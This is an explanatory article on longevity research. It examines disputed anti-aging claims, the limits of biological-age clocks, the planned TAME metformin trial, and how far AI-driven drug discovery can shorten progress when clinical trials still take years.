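On 29 February 2024 Animal Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded with his brother, announced that its supplement had reversed aging in dogs. The company drew on his research into sirtuins and NAD+, a molecule sirtuins need to work. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *Animal Biosciences develops supplements to promote longevity in dogs* (2024), the researchers behind the company's preliminary study had not measured NAD+ levels or markers of worn-out cells, and they called for more research.

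Sinclair was then president of the Academy for Health and Lifespan Research, which sixteen scientists had launched in 2019. The Harvard Gazette's *Longevity and anti-aging research* (2019) said that unfounded claims about longevity could be hard to separate from facts at the time. By 2024 the academy had about 60 members. The Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Star Scientist's Claim of 'Reverse Aging' Draws Hail of Criticism* describes a "cascade of resignations", and Business Insider reports dozens.

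Kaeberlein was one of those who left. He called the claim "the textbook definition of snake oil salesman" in a post quoted in Longevity Newsletter's *Longevity drama*. He was still angry in November 2025, when he told von Zielbauer that Sinclair had "lied" (*The Longevity Scientist Willing to Call Out Grifters and Liars*, 2025). Barzilai, usually a milder critic, told the Journal that the data were not good and that "the selling is a step too far". The academy's members later elected Barzilai president.

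Sinclair said the company had misquoted him. He had approved the wording "proven to reverse the effects of aging in dogs", which he considered reasonable. This claim is weaker than the company's, since a painkiller for arthritis also reverses an effect of aging. But both versions use "proven", which is too strong for a preliminary study.

Kaeberlein's own project gives dogs rapamycin and measures how long they live. Charles Brenner, a biochemist at the City of Hope medical center, is sceptical of Sinclair and advises a supplement company himself. He told Medical Xpress (2024) that the dog trial was "worth a try" because it measures actual lifespan, but he did not predict that the drug would work.

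### How biological-age clocks work

A biological-age clock is a statistical model that estimates a person's age or risk of death from molecular measurements. Many clocks use DNA methylation. To build one, researchers collect blood or tissue from thousands of people of known age and measure, at many sites in the DNA, the fraction of copies that carry a methyl group. Software then fits an equation of this form:

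predicted age = w0 + w1·m1 + w2·m2 + … + wn·mn

Each m is the methylated fraction at one site, and each w is the weight the software assigns to that site. The software finds the weights that best reproduce the known ages, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero, so the formula may use only a few hundred of the hundreds of thousands of sites.

A perfect version of this clock would be useless for medicine because it would always return the person's calendar age. The clock's errors are informative because people whose predicted age is higher than their real age tend to die sooner. Researchers therefore fit newer clocks to deaths, or to blood measurements that predict death, instead of calendar age.

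The clock's weights reflect correlations in people who have not taken the drug being tested. Some sites may change because of aging but do no harm themselves. A drug that altered only those sites would lower the reading without changing the risk of death. It could also do damage that the clock does not detect, such as starting a tumour.

The problem is worst for reprogramming, which acts directly on the marks that a methylation clock measures. A lower reading after OSK is a sign of real repair if Sinclair is right that lost epigenetic information drives aging. But the reading may fall even if he is wrong, so it cannot be used to settle the argument between him and his critics.

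Gladyshev and colleagues asked their respondents about a simpler case, a smoker whose biological age falls after quitting. Only 13 people were neutral on whether the smoker had been rejuvenated, and slightly more said no than yes. Kritchevsky and colleagues found more agreement in a panel of experts in aging and clinical trials, 94 percent of whom thought no single biomarker could definitively show that a treatment had slowed aging.

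Kaeberlein objects especially to the clocks that companies sell to consumers. He considers them too imprecise to guide one person's decisions, and the results can differ between brands and between repeat samples. If a test had a typical random error of three years, a customer who took it twice, with an ineffective supplement in between, would have about a one in three chance of seeing their measured age drop by two years or more. Kaeberlein's own company, Optispan, competes for some of the same customers. Brenner doubts that any of these blood measures tracks aging as well as walking speed does.

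Researchers may develop better measures. Barzilai and Steve Horvath, who built one of the first methylation clocks and now works at Altos Labs, both co-wrote Herzog, Poganik and colleagues (2025), *Biomarkers of Aging–NIA Joint Symposium 2024*, a report on research into such measures.

### What Kaeberlein and Austad expect from the science

Kaeberlein and Austad both think aging may be treatable. In 2005, the year of his resveratrol paper, Kaeberlein published evidence that yeast lives longer when a protein called TOR is less active. Rapamycin blocks the same protein in mammals, and Harrison and colleagues cite his work as part of the case for trying it in mice. Kaeberlein thinks drugs like this could give people more healthy years, but he doesn't think they bring anyone close to living to 150.

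The rapamycin results may explain why two people can read the same data differently. *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice*, an explainer from the Jackson Laboratory, the Maine site, equates the gain to ten more years for a 60-year-old. That would be a huge public-health success, though most of the people who benefited would still die in their nineties or earlier. But the longest-lived mice gained 9 to 14 percent, and the same gain would raise Calment's 122 years to between 133 and 139. To win his wager, Austad needs only one such outlier and a somewhat better drug.

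Nobody knows whether the percentages carry over from mice to people. Mice live for two or three years, and humans may already have some of the protections that rapamycin gives a mouse.

A five-year slowing of molecular aging would satisfy Austad, but it is weaker evidence than Kritchevsky's panel would accept. It seems a fair basis for a forecast, provided the measure has been checked against deaths, though a regulator would not accept it as proof today.

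### The TAME trial

Barzilai would get around the missing surrogate by counting diseases. His proposed trial, Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), would test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays several age-related diseases at once. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, an August 2026 review, describes a planned six-year trial in more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 80 without diabetes. Kritchevsky and colleagues describe a trial with 3,000 participants and five years of treatment and follow-up.

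Half the participants would take metformin and half a placebo. The main outcome combines heart attacks and related emergencies, severe heart failure, stroke, most cancers, dementia or milder cognitive impairment, and death. The planners chose the trial's size to detect a 20 percent reduction in this combined outcome.

A rough calculation shows why they combined so many conditions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction, with the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, a two-group trial needs about

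4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630

people who suffer the outcome. If 2 percent of participants died each year, 3,000 people would produce fewer than 300 deaths in five years. A trial that counted only deaths would need more than twice as many people or far more time.

Barzilai also wants a regulatory precedent. The FDA approves drugs for particular conditions, and aging is not one of them, so a company with an aging drug has to seek approval for treating a disease instead. According to *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials*, TAME could be the first study to establish aging, or at least having several chronic diseases at once, as a condition that drugs can be approved to treat. Companies could then copy the trial's design.

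Even if a trial succeeded, scientists could still disagree about whether the treatment had slowed aging. In the survey by Kritchevsky and colleagues, 58 percent agreed that a treatment has slowed aging if it delays many diseases that share few risk factors other than age, short of the 66 percent required for consensus. Metformin is hard to judge even by that test, because it lowers blood sugar, and high blood sugar contributes to heart disease, stroke and probably dementia. The effect would also be small compared with the forecasts of living to 150, since a 20 percent cut in the risk of death adds less than three years in the Gompertz illustration.

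The trial has not begun. The August 2026 review still calls it planned, and the trial lacked funding as of September. Funding is hard to find partly because metformin is a cheap generic drug, so no company could expect to earn back the cost of a large trial.

### The evidence for metformin

The mouse evidence for metformin is weak. When the Interventions Testing Program gave mice both metformin and rapamycin, they lived up to 26 percent longer, but this was not significantly better than earlier results with the same dose of rapamycin alone.

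Much of the human evidence for metformin comes from medical records. Patients who start metformin have lower death rates than patients on sulfonylureas, an older class of diabetes drug, and in some studies lower rates than people without diabetes. The August 2026 review warns that these comparisons can mislead because doctors may prescribe metformin to healthier patients, and people who take their pills reliably often look after themselves in other ways.

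There is less randomized evidence. In the *Metformin in Longevity Study* (MILES), 14 older people with impaired glucose tolerance took metformin for six weeks, and researchers compared each person's results with their own results on a placebo. *A Critical Review of the Evidence That Metformin Is a Putative Anti-Aging* reports that the drug changed the activity of aging-related genes in muscle and fat. The trial was too small and short to show whether anyone stayed healthier.

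The Diabetes Prevention Program assigned people at high risk of diabetes to metformin, a programme of diet and exercise, or a placebo. About two decades later, researchers counted the illnesses that 1,173 of them had accumulated. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports that the lifestyle group did better than the placebo group and the metformin group did not. The result is the closest thing to a preview of TAME, and it is discouraging. It isn't decisive, because some people in the placebo group probably developed diabetes and took metformin later, which would shrink any difference between the two groups.

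Reviewers still disagree about metformin. The American Physiological Society's *Rethinking Metformin* (2026) questions the drug's reputation as an anti-aging treatment but acknowledges its good safety record in diabetes. A more favourable review, summarized in Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026), leaves open who would benefit and how to measure the benefit.

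Barzilai replies that only trials in people can settle the matter. He told Mikhail (2024), in *Top aging expert says these 4 FDA-approved drugs hold promise*, that he wants evidence "from clinical trials, not if it cured an animal". That is a reasonable answer to the mouse data, since a drug can fail in mice and work in people, and metformin's long safety record makes it a sensible first candidate. But he has not always applied that standard himself. By 2023 he had taken metformin for ten years without having diabetes, and he told Fortune's *Is reverse aging already possible?* (2023), "We know that it targets aging."

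## Which steps AI speeds up, according to each

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He likens such AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his argument that another doubling of life expectancy, to 150, is "on trend" because it rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. At Davos in January 2025, he said that "a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy" and that AI might deliver it in five to ten years, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*.

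Nobody can reach 150 that soon, since even someone who is 115 today would need another 35 years, so the forecast only makes sense as a claim that the necessary treatments will exist. The appeal to a trend is weak, because medicine can't repeat the 20th century's gain in life expectancy from saving children and young mothers.

Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. He guesses that AI could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, but he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one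 year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them.

Direct replies to Amodei from Sinclair, Kaeberlein, Austad, Barzilai or the scientists at Altos are hard to find. Gizmodo paired Amodei's forecast with Olshansky's complaint about people who promise lives of 120 or 150 years, but Olshansky had made that complaint months earlier, about longevity claims in general. When these scientists discuss AI, they mostly discuss particular tasks in their own laboratories.

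### Sinclair's virtual screen

Sinclair makes the largest claims. He wants a pill because gene therapy is hard to deliver to the whole body. In Dubai in December 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı, he said that his laboratory and St. Jude, an American children's research hospital, had used AI to screen more than 65 billion virtual molecules for such a pill. By his account, the job took a few weeks and cost $100,000 in 2026, but would have taken 160 years and trillions of dollars in 2022.

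That works out at about 650,000 molecules per dollar. The price can be so low because virtual molecules are descriptions of chemical structures, most of which chemists have never made. In a typical screen, researchers start with a three-dimensional model of a protein they want a drug to act on. Software then docks each molecule, which means trying it against the protein in many positions, and scores the fit. Researchers can speed this up further by docking only a sample of the molecules and using machine learning to predict the scores of the rest. They end up with a list of molecules ranked by score.

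Chemists then have to make the top candidates and check that they bind to the protein, since many high scorers don't. Biologists have to find out whether the remaining molecules enter cells, have the intended effect and leave the cell's identity intact. Researchers then test the drug in animals, to look for side effects and see how long it stays in the body, and finally in people. A virtual screen doesn't shorten any of these steps. For reprogramming, even the choice of protein is uncertain, because researchers understand little about how the Yamanaka factors can make such varied cell types younger. Anadolu Ajansı's report does not name the protein.

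Sinclair's figures also vary. *AI Just Compressed 160 Years of Aging Research*, Summify's automatic summary of an interview he gave in April 2026, gives the figures as 8 billion molecules, a saving of billions of dollars and a search lasting months. He also told Max 8 billion, but for the search for the "observer" molecule. The estimate of 160 years stayed the same when the number of molecules grew eightfold to 65 billion, which would have taken 1,300 years at the rate implied in April. There may have been two screens of different sizes, but then at least one of the 160-year comparisons is wrong.

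No laboratory would have set out to test billions of molecules by hand, so AI did not take 160 years off a real schedule. Without it, Sinclair's group would have tested far fewer molecules and might have missed the best ones. The wider search is valuable, but it does not amount to 160 years of progress. Sinclair himself still allows two decades for the rest of the work. In the April interview, he expected substantial rejuvenation of several organs within 20 years and said that a full simulation of even one cell was out of reach for the foreseeable future.

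### SL-100

Sinclair hopes that ER-100 will be replaced by SL-100, a mixture of chemicals meant to imitate the reprogramming genes. When he described it to Max as "whole-body rejuvenation", his laboratory had been working on it for more than a year. But in June 2026 the laboratory was only starting to use AI to improve its oral drugs, according to MIT Technology Review's *David Sinclair plans to test whole-body rejuvenation drugs in the XPrize competition* (2026). The original SL-100 therefore probably didn't come from the big screen, which is more likely to supply better ingredients or a successor.

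The mouse evidence is thin. Sinclair said in Dubai that a liquid candidate had restored movement within a month in mice that researchers had made age early. Anadolu Ajansı didn't report whether this was SL-100, how many mice received it or what happened to untreated ones. Like the progeria mice, these animals are a poor guide to normal aging. In June Sinclair called the contents of SL-100 "highly, highly confidential" and said he would publish the animal studies only after a full investigation of safety and efficacy. Sinclair was still waiting for a pathology report on the mice when Max visited.

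Vadim Gladyshev, the Harvard biologist who co-wrote the survey on definitions of aging, has reported a failure with the same general approach. His group implanted mice with pumps that released seven reprogramming compounds. He told MIT Technology Review that low doses had no effect and high doses were toxic. Gladyshev is on a rival team in the contest Sinclair has entered, but he also said that improving the combinations makes sense. Sinclair says his current mixture improves on an earlier one with six ingredients.

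The contest, XPrize Healthspan, offers $101 million in awards. The top prize requires a relative improvement of at least ten years in immune, cognitive and muscle function after one year of treatment. James Clement, who runs the research organization Betterhumans, said he was already running trials of an oral reprogramming cocktail for Sinclair's team. Doctors can prescribe approved medicines for unusual purposes, so a mixture of existing drugs can reach volunteers quickly, with or without AI. Sinclair told Friend that the prize had shifted the field's attention from mice to people and called this "our Wright-brothers moment". A win would be strong evidence that a treatment improves function, but one year is too short to show that it extends life.

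### AI at Altos Labs

Altos uses AI to evaluate experiments as well as plan them. When Max visited, a microscopist and a computational scientist were comparing treatments for stressed skin cells. A program picked out the tissue that had responded best, and the microscopist said this would "eliminate all of the subjectivity". The program should make scoring faster and more consistent. But the two scientists were training it, so its scores will reflect their judgment of what healthy tissue looks like, and tissue can look younger without working better.

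Altos Labs is also building generative models meant to connect the health of cells with the health of whole organs. It trains them on its own experiments and outside data. Models like these could help researchers choose safe doses for reprogramming, but Altos's public description includes no measure of how well they predict.

Belmonte told Max that AI was enormously speeding up his attempt to improve the Yamanaka factors through genetic changes, and made his 30-year guess about the hallmarks of aging in the same conversation. The two statements are compatible if most of the 30 years will be spent on steps that AI doesn't speed up much, such as waiting to see whether treated animals develop tumours. Max doesn't report how Belmonte arrived at the number, so this is only a guess at his reasoning.

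A faster search for molecules would not have prevented a failed patient trial described by Joan Mannick, Altos's chief medical officer. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), a summary of a public meeting with US regulators that May, recounts her talk on low doses of drugs that block mTOR, the protein rapamycin acts on. In early studies, older people who took them responded better to flu vaccines and had fewer respiratory infections. A later trial failed, partly because it counted respiratory symptoms even when no laboratory test had confirmed an infection.

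### Kaeberlein's worm robots

Kaeberlein doubted that AI alone could find treatments that work in ways nobody has thought of yet, "because the training sets will be constrained to what you already know". He said this in an interview from about 2022, Lifespan Research Institute's *Dr. Matt Kaeberlein on WormBot and the Dog Aging Project*.

He thinks the field knows too little. Researchers have known since the 1930s that animals live longer on fewer calories, and he is disappointed that in almost a century they have found no better treatment, apart from genetic changes. He thinks they keep returning to the same few mechanisms. He says grant reviewers reject an open-ended search as a "fishing expedition", so he helped start a company, Ora Biomedical, to run such a search.

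The company uses a machine called WormBot. A robot moves a camera over 144 small wells, each with about 30 worms, and photographs every well about every ten minutes. Neural networks find the worms in the pictures, and software works out when each one dies. One run measures over 4,000 lifespans in about a month. The company aimed to be able to test 100,000 treatments a year. At one well per treatment and one run a month, that would take 58 machines, not counting any needed for untreated comparison worms, and the laboratory had about five.

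In early runs, metformin lengthened the worms' lives by 10 to 20 percent in most experiments. Some other approved drugs added 50 to 70 percent, and a few combinations with metformin added 300 percent. The worms came from a short-lived strain that makes amyloid beta, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, in its muscles, so a drug could lengthen their lives by countering that protein and do nothing for a normal worm. Kaeberlein acknowledged this criticism and said his group was testing it.

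Kaeberlein wanted more experimental results, and with WormBot he used AI to collect them. Amodei also counts poor data among the main limits on biology. He expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them with laboratory robots, as well as analysing old data. But worms are unusually quick to test. Kaeberlein's rapamycin trial in dogs, with a planned 580 animals, needs one year of treatment and two of follow-up to detect a 9 percent change in lifespan. He found the wait frustrating, and said the same study in people would be decades behind.

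His remark about training sets is now about four years old, and he may have changed his mind since.

### Austad and Barzilai

Austad and Barzilai have said little in public about AI, and we can't infer what they think of it from their views on other subjects. In *Longevity roundtable*, Attia (2025) talked with Austad, Kaeberlein and Richard Miller, who studies aging in mice, about obstacles including funding and translating results from animals to people.

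At the May 2026 meeting, Barzilai presented a 12-point scale for judging how well the evidence supports existing drugs as treatments for aging, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, scored 12, partly because they reduced mortality by about 40 percent. He also named metformin, GLP-1 drugs such as those used for weight loss, and bisphosphonates, which treat osteoporosis. Chemists have already discovered these drugs, and he wants researchers to study some of them more directly as treatments for aging.

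### An illustration: faster discovery, same trials

Suppose that a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test in people. If AI makes discovery s times faster, the total in years is

5/s + 7

| Change | Discovery | Testing in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Testing twice as fast | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
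| Both discovery ten times and testing twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

A tenfold speed-up of discovery cuts the total time by less than 40 percent, and speeding it up further would save at most another six months. AI could save more by preventing failures. If a drug fails at the end of testing and the company has to start again, the total is 15 years even with the faster discovery. A model that predicted the failure would halve that time.

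Amodei thinks AI could produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, so that developers need fewer rounds of human trials, and he says this matters especially for aging. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies aging, goes further, arguing in FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* that models of patients could cut trials from years to months or weeks. Kaeberlein's objection about training data is strongest here. No treatment has yet been shown to slow aging in people, so a model has no successful examples to learn from.

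Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a drug with a large effect could be approved in about a year. For aging, that timeline depends on whether a treatment reverses aging or only slows it.

In a trial of 3,000 people, 2 percent of whom would normally die each year, a treatment that gave 70-year-olds the death risk of 60-year-olds would cut their risk by 58 percent at once, assuming that risk doubles every eight years of age. By the formula used above for TAME, the trial would need only about 42 deaths to detect this, which would take about a year. A treatment that halved the rate at which risk grows would be much harder to detect. The treated group's risk would be only 4 percent lower than the untreated group's after one year, and 20 percent lower after five. Detecting the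 difference within five years would require roughly 2,700 deaths, at least nine times as many as would occur in the trial.

Amodei's argument therefore works well for the kind of rejuvenation Sinclair hopes for and badly for a drug that only slows aging. Even a rejuvenation drug would need longer follow-up to check for cancer.

Much larger trials could also save time. At the May meeting, David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine described rodent experiments in which his laboratory counted deaths in very large groups over a short period. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that the results agreed well with those of full lifespan studies. Allison thinks the same method could work in people with enough participants, though AI would not provide them.

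### Rentosertib and the aging clocks

Researchers could also shorten trials by using a surrogate endpoint, such as a biological-age clock, instead of counting deaths. Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI, shows how hard that is. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, by blocking the protein TNIK. Insilico used AI to choose TNIK as the target because the protein seemed to be involved in both scarring and six of the hallmarks of aging.

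Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, describes a study in *Nature Biotechnology* that looked for an effect on aging. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins in repeated blood samples from 42 participants in a mid-stage trial, then applied six aging clocks that different groups had built in different ways. All six pointed broadly towards a younger biological age.

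Six favourable clocks are stronger evidence than one, because clocks often disagree. But the six readings aren't independent, since they all come from the same blood samples, taken from 42 people. A scarred lung may also release proteins that raise the clocks' age estimates. If the drug heals the lung, those proteins fall and every clock reads younger, even if the rest of the body is aging as fast as before. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this effect from slower aging throughout the body.

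A trial in older people without lung disease would be a more direct test, because they would have no scarring to heal. Researchers could also run the same clocks on patients who improve on a different lung drug that isn't expected to affect aging. If their readings fell just as far, lung healing would be the likelier explanation for the drop in the original trial.

Steven Kozlowski, chief scientist in the FDA commissioner's office, said at the May meeting that no aging biomarker had been validated as a surrogate or even met the lower standard of being "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, has committed up to $144 million to a programme called PROSPR, which is looking for measurements that predict a benefit. Its seven teams will still have to follow people long enough to see whether those whose measurements improve live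 longer or stay healthier.
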